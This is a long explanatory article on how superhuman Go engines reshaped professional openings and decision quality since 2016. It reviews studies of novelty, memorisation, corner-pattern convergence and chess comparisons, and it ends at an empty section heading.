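# How superhuman Go programs changed human play, and what this shows about machines changing culture

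## Go, its opening traditions and the arrival of stronger machines

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,000 years ago. Most of its strongest professionals have come from China, Japan and Korea, where each generation of players learned how to begin a game from the one before and corrected what it had learned. In March 2016 a computer program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Within a few years professionals had replaced openings that their teachers had relied on for decades with ones from engines, programs that play Go and evaluate positions. Anthropologists and psychologists have since used the episode to study what happens to a human tradition once machines outperform the people who keep it going.

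### How the game works

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and Black goes first. Stones never move, but players remove enemy stones that they have completely surrounded. Players may not repeat an earlier position. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so most of the game is a contest over territory, the points a player has enclosed.

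Surrounding territory takes the fewest stones in a corner, where two edges of the board form part of the boundary. It takes more along a side, which has one edge, and the most in the centre, which has none. Players therefore traditionally start in the corners, then move to the sides and finally the centre. They name the usual first points by counting lines from the two nearest edges. A stone on the 3-3 point secures the corner at once but has little influence beyond it. A stone on the 4-4 point has more influence towards the centre but leaves the corner open to invasion. The 3-4 point is a compromise between the two. Once both sides have stones in a corner, they often follow a corner pattern (*joseki* in Japanese), an established sequence of moves that players think gives both sides a fair result.

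Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation in points, called komi. Japanese players began experimenting with it in the 1920s and 1930s, and the usual amount later rose from 4.5 points to 6.5. Komi puts Black behind at the start, so Black cannot play the opening as safely as before. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one can begin with handicap stones on the board.

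Handicaps give some idea of how far engines have pulled ahead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a three-game match against the engine KataGo but won the match (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). His win in the second game was the first by any professional in an official game against KataGo. He received a two-stone handicap in that game, worth roughly one extra move (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

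### Openings as a tradition

The rules of Go allow almost any opening, but players have used very few. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. There are 16,902 ways to play the first two moves, not counting rotations and reflections of the board. The players in these games tried 256 of them, and just eight account for nine-tenths of the games.

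Favoured openings have changed over time. In seventeenth-century China, custom fixed the positions of the first four stones. In Japan, openings with two 3-4 stones in adjacent corners were common for hundreds of years but have since almost disappeared. Schools with hereditary titles, whose players competed before the shogun, passed on knowledge of what to play. Later, players learned from the Japan Go Institute (founded in 1924), newspapers that printed the week's games, and a large literature on opening theory. Opponents also usually review a game together afterwards.

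Leading players had considerable influence over which openings others used. Beheim describes a reply for White, at the eighth move of a well-known opening, that became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play.

In the early 1930s Go Seigen took part in the largest upheaval in the record. He, Kitani Minoru and other young professionals in Japan argued that the old order of corners, sides and centre undervalued the centre. They began games on the 4-4 and 3-3 points and sometimes on the middle point. The most famous example is Go Seigen's game against Honinbo Shusai, the holder of the highest title, which began in October 1933. Go Seigen opened on a 3-3 point, a 4-4 point and the centre, and lost by two points. Historians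 call this movement *shin fuseki*, "new opening". The radical phase lasted three or four years, and most of its experiments had died out by the early 1990s, though a few became standard.

Professionals had already overturned their openings once without a machine, so a burst of new openings after 2016 does not by itself show that AlphaGo had an effect only a machine could have.

### Learning from one another before the engines

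Cultural evolution is the study of how learned behaviour changes in a population through variation, transmission and selection. In Go, variation occurs when someone plays a move that others are not playing. Transmission occurs when another player learns the move from a printed record, a teacher or a review after the game. Selection is whatever makes some moves spread and others die out. Moves can spread because they win, but expert opinion also affects selection, as when Go Seigen ruled in 1996 against a move that was winning a reasonable share of its games.

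Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, measured these processes two years before AlphaGo's match with Lee. They tracked whether Black played the first stone on the 4-4 point. The move's modern spread began in 1968 with the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki, who won 64% of games over the next five years, when Black's average was 61.5%. By 1977, Black opened on the 4-4 point in 78% of professional games. Nearly 80% of White players answered with the same move in the late 1960s, but only about 30% did by 1977, because players had adopted other replies, at least two of which won more often. The 4-4 opening then became less common before reaching a second peak of 82% in 1996.

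To find out whether players were copying one another, Beheim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 31,137 games by 207 professionals. In simplified form it reads:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.13 + 2.24*x* + 2.35*y* + further terms

Here *p* is the probability that Black opens on the 4-4 point, *x* is the share of the player's own games in the previous two years that opened there, minus one half, and *y* is the same quantity for professionals as a whole. When *x* and *y* are both zero, the model gives a probability of 53.2%. If *x* stays at zero but 60% of professionals' recent games used the move, *y* is 0.1 and the probability rises to 59.0%. If the move had also been winning ten percentage points more often than the rival 3-4 point, the probability is 61.4%. For the average player, what others were doing predicted the choice about as well as personal habit did.

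Players varied widely around the average. Professionals aged 14 to 18 followed the crowd most. Lee Sedol was among the individual players who followed it most closely, while Takemiya almost ignored it.

The model cannot show who copied whom, or whether players were imitating successful moves or successful people. Beheim and colleagues point out that copying successful people can spread moves that have no benefit. Still, the study gives a baseline for the years before the engines, when professionals watched each other, adopted moves that were popular and winning, and looked for answers to them.

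### From watching an engine to owning one

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves from human games and then had it play millions of games against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one. People most remember the 37th move of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players traditionally thought this gave the opponent too much territory underneath. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

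Around the turn of the year, an updated AlphaGo appeared online under the names Magister and Master. Fortune (2017) reported that it won all 60 of its games against leading professionals, including Ke Jie of China, then the world champion. Professionals could now study dozens of games by a player stronger than any of them. But the records showed only the moves AlphaGo chose in the positions that arose, so professionals could not find out from them what it would have played in their own games.

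That changed in 2017. In February the engine Leela became available to the public. In October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned from the rules and self-play, without human games, and after three days of training beat the 2016 version by 100 games to nil. DeepMind did not release the program, but others could build on the published method. Leela Zero, an open-source engine on the same plan, followed within months, and KataGo in 2019. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), an essay by a competitive player, dates the wide availability of superhuman open-source engines, and of interfaces for exploring their choices, to 2017. A player can enter any position and see the engine's preferred moves, each with a win rate, which is the engine's estimate, in per cent, of the player's chance of winning from there.

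The change in professional play has at least two possible starting dates. It could have begun in the spring of 2016 if professionals changed because AlphaGo's games impressed them, but hardly before 2017 if they changed because they trained with engines. The Lee match only demonstrated a program's strength, so a study that divides its data there includes in its "after" period a year or so when players had no strong engine at home.

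### One piece of advice, reversed

The early invasion at the 3-3 point is a good example of what changed. Suppose White has a stone on a 4-4 point and Black plays on the 3-3 point underneath it. Black can usually secure a small corner, but White builds a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to say that Black should wait, because while the board was still empty the wall would help White in every direction, and that was worth more than Black's few points of territory.

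Michelle Kim writes in her MIT Technology Review feature, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (February 2026), that early corner invasions were "a bad bargain". Griffin (2026) repeats this almost word for word in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*.

AlphaGo invaded early at the 3-3 point anyway in several of the Master games. It also left out the short exchange that ended the old corner pattern, in which Black gained a little along the edge and White's reply repaired the weak spot in the wall. Without that exchange, the wall is worth less. Later engines made the same choice, and any player with a laptop could check that the win rate did not fall. Professionals now routinely invade at the 3-3 point in the opening, and a player who opens on a 4-4 point has to expect it.

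Professionals had known about the invasion for generations. The engines changed players' judgement of when it is worth playing and introduced a slightly different way of finishing it. In terms of cultural evolution, this was mostly new selection, with only a little new variation.

### How professionals train now

Shin Jin-seo studies with the Go program KataGo every morning. It marks its suggested next move with a blue spot, and he rearranges the stones to try to understand the suggestion. Before a match, he spends most of his waking day doing this. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading women in the game, said she had to give up what her father, a professional player, had taught her: "The intuition I had built up over the years turned out to be wrong." The screen shows win rates but no explanations, so she learns something closer to a new intuition than a set of reasons. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor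 of Go at Myongji University, thinks even top players have yet to work out the general principles behind the programs' moves.

The feature in Griffin also reports a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go). Shin's moves matched the engine's choice 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5% for all the players in the study. Many positions offer several moves that an engine rates almost equally, so a player can miss its first choice and lose almost nothing. Some of the agreement must also predate the engines, since strong players find plenty of good moves unaided. Without a comparable figure for, say, 2015, we cannot tell from the 28.5% how far professionals have moved towards the engines. Agreement is probably much higher in the opening. Many players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often just what the engine suggests, whereas the middle game has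 too many possibilities to memorise, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

Engines have also changed who gets good teaching. For decades, players reached the top by studying under leading male players and competing in their circles, and Nam says that women had little access to either. Now anyone with a home computer can train with an engine. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Nam credits the better training environment. That is plausible, but other things also changed for women in the game, and there are too few results to isolate the effect of engines.

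### Why researchers use Go

Most claims about technology changing a culture are hard to test because the technology spreads over decades, few people record what they did before, and people disagree about what counts as doing it better. These problems are smaller in Go. Superhuman play arrived within about two years, on dates that anyone can look up. Game records list every move in order, with the players' names and the result. The records are far from an even sample, since nearly all the games before 1945 in Beheim's collection come from Japan and more than half of the whole collection dates from after 2007. They also omit the players' reasons for their moves, but few other human activities have left records as complete.

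A superhuman engine can grade a professional's move from 1950 on the same scale as one from 2021. Before 2016, people could judge such a move only by the opinions of other professionals, who had learned from the same tradition, or by the result of the game, which depends on some two hundred other moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used an engine to grade more than 5.8 million moves in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, and concluded that professionals' decisions improved once such engines existed.

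## The 2023 study of 5.8 million professional moves

Shin and colleagues measured how good professional Go players' moves were and how early in a game players did something new. The games were played from 1950 to 2021 and come from Games of Go on Disk, a commercial collection of records. The researchers used only the first 60 moves of each game, so their 5,857,513 moves represent nearly 98,000 games. They chose that limit because an earlier study, Shin, Kim and Kim's *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), suggested that players had learned from engines mostly in the early part of the game.

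### How the two indices work

To grade a move, the researchers gave the engine KataGo the position that the player had faced. KataGo picked its own best move there. It then estimated the player's win rate after that move and after the one the player really made. The Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference:

quality = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human's move)

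Suppose KataGo's move would give the player a 52% win rate and the player's own move would give 47%. The player's move gives up five percentage points, so its quality is 95. A player who plays KataGo's move scores 100, even in a lost position, because the index compares two moves from the same position.

The Novelty Index is calculated without a Go engine. For each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the collection, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If an earlier game had the same first 11 moves in the same order, but none had continued with the same 12th, the game scores 48. A game that first differs from all earlier games at move 7 scores 53.

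Each game has only one novel move in this sense. Later moves count as ordinary, even though they also belong to a sequence that nobody has played before. A new blunder also counts the same as a discovery.

### A flat line and then a rise

For each year, Shin and colleagues estimated how much better or worse professionals played than in 1950, after allowing for differences between players. The estimates are nearly flat for 66 years and then rise after 2016 and 2017. They had expected more improvement before the engines, but the only exception they found was in the first ten moves, where quality rose slightly in the 1980s and then fell back. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings in those years but dropped them because they could not tell how good the openings were.

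The flat part of the line is weak evidence that professional Go did not improve between 1950 and 2016. Because the researchers allowed for differences between players, the yearly estimates depend on how the same people's play changed over time. If every generation had entered the profession a little stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, professional Go would have improved while the line stayed flat. The line is much better evidence for the later rise, since stronger newcomers cannot explain why established professionals began to play better within a few years.

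The Novelty Index fell gradually for decades. This was expected, because as more games are recorded, a new game takes more moves to differ from all of them. After the engines arrived, the index rose sharply.

### How much of the improvement comes from novel moves

The title of the paper links the two trends: engines can improve human decisions "by increasing novelty". The evidence for the link is a regression on all 5.86 million moves. In simplified form it reads:

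quality = 0.598 × *after* − 0.608 × *novel* + 0.515 × (*after* × *novel*) + further terms

Here *after* is 1 for moves made after superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier ones, and *novel* is 1 for the first new move of a game and 0 for all others. The other terms adjust for the player and the move number. The coefficients give four averages, which the table shows relative to a non-novel move made before the engines arrived.

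| | Before engines | After engines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| First new move of the game | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |

Novel moves used to be about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. They have improved nearly twice as much as other moves but are still about 0.09 points worse. The abstract's claim that novel decisions "became associated with higher decision quality" is true only in the sense that their quality rose faster.

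Novel moves are also rare. The paper does not calculate their share of the overall improvement, but its coefficients allow a rough estimate. In a game with 59 ordinary moves and one novel move, the ordinary moves contribute 59 × 0.598, or about 35.3 points of improvement, and the novel move contributes 1.1. Novel moves therefore directly account for only about 3% of the rise. If they had improved only as much as the others, the average gain per move would have been 0.598 instead of 0.606.

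Novelty could still matter indirectly. A new move at move 8 changes the positions that follow, and both players may handle these better than the old ones. A good new move also stops being novel once other people copy it into the same sequence, so most of its benefit would count under ordinary moves in the index. In cultural evolution terms, the 3% is the immediate contribution of variation, and much of the remainder could come from transmission. But the regression does not test these indirect effects. Its results fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that studying with engines improved players' moves in general and also led them to leave old sequences earlier.

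Shin and colleagues are more careful in the text than in the title. They write that engines "may have prompted" players to abandon traditional strategies, which "in turn may have improved their decision-making". Their questions for future research include whether engines improved decision quality by increasing novelty and, if not, what other mechanism might be responsible.

### Did players just learn the moves by heart?

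The memorisation hypothesis is the view that players improved by memorising engine moves rather than understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested it in five ways.

About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice. The researchers removed these and found a similar improvement in the remaining 60%, which players could not have copied from KataGo's best moves. They also divided the games into blocks of ten moves and found that quality rose as far as move 50. By move 21, about 99% of games have reached a whole-board position that is not in the record, so after that players almost always face positions new to them. Quality also rose in players' replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, when a player relying on a memorised line would have had to start thinking.

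The other two tests concern novelty. The first found that novel moves came earlier in the game after 2016 even when they differed from KataGo's choice. For the second, the researchers had an engine generate 600,000 moves by playing itself, and added them to the record as if the games had taken place just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. If players had been copying whole openings from engines, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed. Shin and colleagues concluded that memorisation cannot be the only explanation, but their results don't rule out that it is a large part of it.

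TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player, thinks all of these tests fail to account for how people memorise in Go. Chess players memorise whole positions because the whole board matters to the next move, whereas Go players memorise corner patterns, and early in the game the four corners have little effect on one another. In a practice game from the player's essay, the positions from move 7 onward were not in a database of 80,000 games, but by move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Early positions also tend to offer more than ten moves that engines rate almost equally, and strong players know most of them. They can therefore depart from KataGo's first choice, or answer an opponent who has, and still play moves they have learned.

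This is a strong objection, and it also applies to the 600,000 added moves. If every professional had learned the same engine pattern for one corner, they would still combine it with different patterns in the other three, so few of their games would match an engine's game move for move. The tests give good evidence that professionals didn't memorise entire openings, which hardly any Go player would have suspected them of doing, but they cannot rule out that professionals memorised corner patterns.

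The essay also doesn't establish that memorised corners explain everything. A player still has to choose the pattern that suits the rest of the board. TuesdayBornWhale estimates that such choices amount to at most five to ten real decisions before move 60, but the estimate comes from one person's tournament games. Professionals had memorised corner patterns long before 2016, so if memorisation accounts for most of the gain, players may be studying much as they always did, but from better material.

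### What happened after move 60

TuesdayBornWhale also argues that professionals have not improved in the part of the game that usually decides who wins. According to the essay, the 2021 study found better play only up to move 60, and the first 60 moves rarely decide a game.

The 2021 study did not quite find this. Shin and colleagues used the engine Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, counting each player's moves separately. They found an improvement in each player's first 50 moves, which is about the first 100 moves of the game, but none in each player's moves 51 to 140. The mistake is understandable, since the 2023 paper cites the 2021 study as its reason for stopping at move 60.

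The correction matters because the average game in the 2021 data lasted 216 moves. By move 100 the opening is over and fights in different parts of the board have begun to affect one another, so memorised corner sequences are a less plausible explanation for better play. Still, the essay is right that the gain faded and that no improvement was visible in the second half of the game.

The win-rate scale could be part of the reason. On TuesdayBornWhale's computer, White's win rate on an empty board is 60% with a komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5. One point on the board therefore changes the win rate by about 16 percentage points when the game is even. Once a player's win rate has dropped to 10%, no mistake can lower it by more than 10 percentage points. The essay uses this to argue that the index exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones. But the same effect would make real improvement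 late in the game harder to see, which weakens the essay's conclusion that players have stagnated there.

### Looking for players without engines

Nearly all professionals got engines at about the same time, so the 2023 study has no comparison group. Something else around 2017 could in principle have caused the rise.

The 2021 study comes closest to filling this gap. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where professional players have little free time, no powerful computer and at most one tournament game a month. Shin and colleagues compared players who were serving with those who were not. After Leela Zero was released in October 2017, players with access to engines improved, while those in the military showed no clear improvement. However, the soldiers also missed ordinary practice and played few games, which makes their results noisy and could also explain why they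 didn't improve.

The same study helps date the start of the change. Korean professionals hardly improved between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and October 2017. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing an engine's "reasoning processes" and not just its moves. That term overstates what players saw, which was win rates and expected continuations.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied who benefited. They graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019 by 1,241 professionals from several countries, and compared play before and after the release of Leela in February 2017. Before the release, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points in the chance of winning compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%, and players' moves matched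 the engine's first choice more often. The improvement grew from quarter to quarter, which fits training better than a sudden change of fashion.

Players at every level improved. The weakest improved most, by up to 49%, compared with up to 45% for the top tenth. Players under 27 gained 0.2 to 0.27 points more per move than older players, and Chinese and Korean players gained more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so practice against a weak program does not seem to have been enough.

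These comparisons strongly suggest that engines contributed to the rise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are imperfect, because older players also used engines and nobody recorded how much each person trained with one. Since both groups used engines, the difference between young and old should understate the full effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike.

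### Engines as teachers and graders

Researchers use an engine to grade players who also study with engines. KataGo and Leela Zero learned in similar ways and probably rate some of the same kinds of moves highly. A professional who adopts these moves will score higher whether or not the moves are better.

In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier version of their work, Shin, Kim and Kim checked their measure against a known case of cheating, in which a 13-year-old professional used an engine during an online game in September 2020. She gave up an average of 1.02 percentage points per move in that game, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 professional games. The measure can evidently detect engine moves, but this does not answer the objection that it favours players who imitate engines.

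Results between humans are better evidence because they don't depend on an engine's judgment. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. The group whose moves improved more by the engine's standard also began to win more. Age may explain some of this, since Choi and colleagues grouped players by their age in February 2017, and over the five years the younger group was maturing while the older group was growing older. After adjusting for rank and other differences, they estimate a gain of 2.4 percentage points instead of 5.4.

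Professionals probably improve by imitating a program that beats all of them, but how much they improve is less certain. The program may prefer a move because of a follow-up that a human would not find, so a professional who copies the move may gain less from it than the program would.

### More complicated positions

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that professionals have also changed how they play later in the game, which suggests that they did more than memorise new openings. The researchers had KataGo predict who would own each point on the board, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas were affected together. From this they built a network of dependencies. Their measure of "tension" is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when many unsettled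 parts of the board depend strongly on one another.

In professional games, tension stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has remained high. It is highest in the middle game, where it was also higher after 2016 than before. AlphaGo cannot have started the rise, which began eight years earlier. Cerioli and colleagues note that the first version of Crazy Stone and similar programs appeared around 2008, but these programs were too weak to teach professionals much, and only the timing connects them to the rise.

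Higher tension does not mean better play. Random moves produce more tension than professional play, and beginners' games have even more. Cerioli and colleagues also found that changes in tension had little to do with changes in win rate. They counted mistakes that cost at least three points, and found that professionals make almost none in the first 40 moves but make them on 5 to 10% of moves in the middle game. Those figures cover only players after 2016, so they cannot show whether professionals now handle complicated positions better than their predecessors did. The study is evidence that style changed beyond the opening, but it does not establish whether the change was an improvement.

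### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 shows prepared and independent play within a single game. He had a two-stone handicap throughout. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

For the second game, Shin Jin-seo changed his plan and chose the "flying dagger", according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). This long corner pattern fills much of the board early and leaves an opponent less room to catch up. He wanted to keep his handicap, which was worth about 17 points. He presumably knew the pattern by heart, but in the middle game he was past his preparation, and when KataGo attacked he had to work out his replies at the board. He said afterwards that the opening had gone to plan but that at one point in the middle game he had thought he would lose. He won by 4.5 points after 299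 moves.

He won the third game by 11.5 points, mostly by avoiding fights. His win rate at the start of that game was 99%, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), but he had lost the first game with the same handicap. The win rate estimates what would happen if both sides played on at about KataGo's level, which even the best human player does not do. The Decision Quality Index has the same limitation, because it measures how much a move would hurt the chances of a player who could follow it up like an engine.

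## Studies of whether openings became more varied or more alike

After 2017, professionals left known sequences earlier in their games, so the Novelty Index rose. But Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that openings became more alike in the corners.

### Corner patterns before and after Leela

The team that had studied which professionals benefited from the release of Leela also analyzed nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a corner pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. They used only the first corner where a fight began, because stones already on the board affect what players choose in the other three. They then calculated each pattern's share of play for each year.

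The pattern that later became the favourite rose from almost 0% of play before Leela's release to 18.7% soon afterwards. The five most popular patterns of the earlier years quickly went out of use. Each year's top four patterns together made up 8–13% of play for about 15 years before the release, and as much as 37% after it.

Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

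HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

The index is the probability that two randomly chosen games from the same year have the same pattern. With 200 equally common patterns, each has a share of 0.005, and the index is 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. With 20, it is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The index for professional Go rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

Professionals did not literally give up nine patterns in ten. The index squares each pattern's share of play, so common patterns count far more than rare ones. A pattern with 18.7% of play contributes 0.187², or 0.035. If the other three of the top four patterns equally divide the rest of their combined 37%, they add about 0.011. If these figures are from roughly the same year, the four patterns account for about nine-tenths of the index. The remaining 63% of play could still include a hundred or more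 different sequences.

The study has no comparison group, but concentration had been stable for so long before 2017 that a gradual trend is unlikely to explain the jump. A bigger worry is that Choi and colleagues dropped sequences in which the players did not alternate, which excludes those where a player breaks off in a corner to play elsewhere. If professionals learned from engines to do this more often, or in more varied ways, the study would miss it.

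Professionals also began to spend less of their clock time on these patterns and more on the later parts of the game, as one would expect if they had worked out the corner sequences before the game.

### Why the strongest players converged most

Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of professionals, classifying each pattern by the player who started it. Before 2017 the two groups concentrated on common patterns to about the same degree. In 2003 the ten most common patterns made up 4.0% of those started by the top group and 2.5% of those started by the bottom group. In 2021 the figures were 66.8% and 52.6%.

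The researchers explain the difference by "absorptive capacity", the knowledge a person needs to use new knowledge. A top player can better work out why an engine's pattern is good and handle the moves that follow it. Top players also had nobody stronger to learn from until engines arrived.

This is plausible, but the data also fit simpler explanations. The best players may spend more hours with engines, or they may need to know the fashionable patterns because their opponents play them.

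This result is compatible with the team's other study, in which the weakest professionals' moves improved most. Weaker players had more mistakes to get rid of, so they could gain more while following the engine less closely. In July 2026, 이 reported Lee Sedol's impression that top players use engines better and that the gap in strength has widened.

### How novelty can rise while diversity falls

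Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) distinguish novelty from diversity in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of research on people and machines creating things together. A work's novelty depends on how far it departs from earlier works, while the diversity of a set of works depends on how much they differ from one another.

Suppose professionals play 100 games in a year and use each of 20 corner patterns five times. The next year, 60 games use the same new pattern, and the other 40 use each of the 20 old patterns twice. More than half the games now contain something new, but the games are much more alike.

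| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Different patterns in use | 20 | 21 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman Index | 0.050 | 0.368 |
| Equivalent number of equally used patterns (1 ÷ HHI) | 20 | 2.7 |
| Shannon diversity | 20 | 6.5 |

Shannon diversity also gives an equivalent number of equally used patterns. It is *e* raised to the sum of −*p* × ln *p*, where *p* is each pattern's share. It gives rare patterns more weight than the HHI does, so the fall looks smaller. A simple count of patterns shows a slight increase.

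If players repeat the second year's choices in the third year, diversity stays just as low, but those choices no longer count as novel. A rise in novelty should therefore fade as other players copy the new choices, even if the change in play is permanent.

Whole-board novelty can last longer, because players can combine memorised corners in new ways. Five patterns for each of the four corners give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and 20 patterns give 160,000, more than the number of games in Beheim's collection. Players can also move between the corners in different orders.

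### Four centuries of first moves

Beheim studied a much longer period and reached a different conclusion. His main measure of diversity covers only the first two moves, one by each player. He repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period and averaged the samples' Shannon diversity, so that the growing number of recorded games would not distort the results.

Openings were more varied in the early 1980s than at any other time since the Second World War. Around 1985, games in which both players opened on 4-4 points in neighbouring corners became much more common and displaced many rarer openings. Diversity hit lows in 1996 and 2012, the second four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. It rose moderately when engines arrived, but openings have remained less varied than in the 1960s and 1970s.

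Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two years have the same mix. The divergence jumped in 2018 but has since returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 show a similar spike. Beheim concludes that engines caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. Youngblood and colleagues cite this result as a warning against inferring lasting change from a burst of novelty.

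"Short-lived" is misleading, because a permanent change would produce the same spike. In the example with 100 games, the divergence is high between the first and second years and zero between the second and third, even though the new pattern still makes up 60% of play. The fall after the spike shows that openings stopped changing so quickly, but not that players went back to their old ones.

Beheim has better evidence that the effect was modest. Players developed the main families of openings in use today during the twentieth century. Engines brought back a few rare openings but produced far fewer new ones than appeared in the 1930s. Engines that learned without human games also chose many openings that people already preferred, so professionals had less to unlearn in the opening than some had expected.

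Beheim relates the earlier decline in diversity to how players were connected. Using records of who played whom, he inferred that players formed many small communities after the war and a few very large ones later. Diversity was highest when there were about half as many players as today, and lowest when there were the most players. Closely connected players can quickly settle on the same openings, whereas partly separate groups have time to develop their own. But the number of players, the internet and professional training all changed over the same decades, so the correlation cannot show which of them narrowed the openings.

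### Why the two verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which moves each study counted. Suppose both players open on 4-4 points and Black then invades one of White's corners at the 3-3 point. Beheim's two-move measure puts this game in the same category as a 1990 game without the invasion. Choi and colleagues count the invasion as the start of a different corner pattern. Engines changed what professionals do after their first stones more than where they put those stones, so a measure that stops at move 2 will miss most of the change.

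Beheim's results from further into the game are closer to theirs. He drew trees of the common choices over the first seven moves. After two neighbouring 4-4 stones, the number of common continuations grew greatly during the internet years, then shrank once players had engines.

The studies also cover different time spans. Choi and colleagues' data begin in 2003, when the first two moves had already lost much of their variety, so their "before" period does not represent traditional Go. Beheim compares the engine years with four centuries that include the upheaval of the 1930s, beside which even the largest change in 20 years can look small.

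Youngblood and colleagues argue that attributing convergence to AI requires separating the effect of the engines from that of the networks through which they reached people. Connections between players probably helped engine patterns spread quickly. But those connections had been growing for decades, while the share of the top four corner patterns stayed between 8% and 13% until 2017 and then roughly tripled. Engines are the most likely reason the increase happened when it did. The two studies are compatible if professionals kept most of their general layouts but changed how they play the corners and settled on fewer patterns there.

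### Evidence from chess

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied over 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess, where anyone can ask the engine Stockfish to review a finished game. This let them compare heavy and light users of the engine, which is hard to do with Go professionals. Groups of players who had asked for more reviews used a narrower range of openings.

People who ask for reviews may differ from those who don't, so Riedl and Bogert also examined 42 updates to the site between 2020 and 2023. They compared the diversity of openings across the whole site in the 15 days before and after each update. Diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates whose release notes mentioned "analysis" and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. They found no clear change around random dates. With 30 days on each side, the fall after the analysis updates was 0.27.

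These effects are small, and the word "analysis" in a release note is only a rough sign that an update made people use the engine more or differently. Still, a general trend on the site would not explain why diversity moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of update.

Individual players were also slightly more likely to repeat an opening from their last five games if they had asked for more reviews, and this tendency was stronger among skilled players. Skilled players were also more willing to review games they had lost. This suggests that top Go professionals may converge more partly because they use engines more, or use them better, and not only because they understand more of what they see.

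Riedl and Bogert accept that they cannot rule out "quality convergence", in which players simply stop using bad openings. In that case, some of the lost variety had little value. Quality convergence must explain part of the change in Go if the engines are right, because they rate the new corner patterns as more balanced than the old ones. But engines also rate many early moves almost equally, so professionals seem to have more good options than they use. The chess study gives another reason to doubt that quality is the full explanation. After adjusting for motivation, Riedl and Bogert found that the reviews had no average effect on how accurately people played. Openings can apparently converge without play improving much, although a small gain in the opening might not show up in accuracy over a whole game.

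Over a longer period, chess openings became more varied. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) measured the variety of White's first moves in bits. Between 1400 and 1800 it was 0.33 bits, or about 1.3 equally common moves. By the end of the twentieth century it was 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves. AlphaZero, a chess engine that learned by playing itself, started from all 20 possible first moves and ended its training with 2.86 bits, or about seven moves. That figure describes the moves it considered promising before calculating ahead, not the moves it played. Even so, a very strong engine can find more first moves promising than human players commonly use.

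### What professionals say about style

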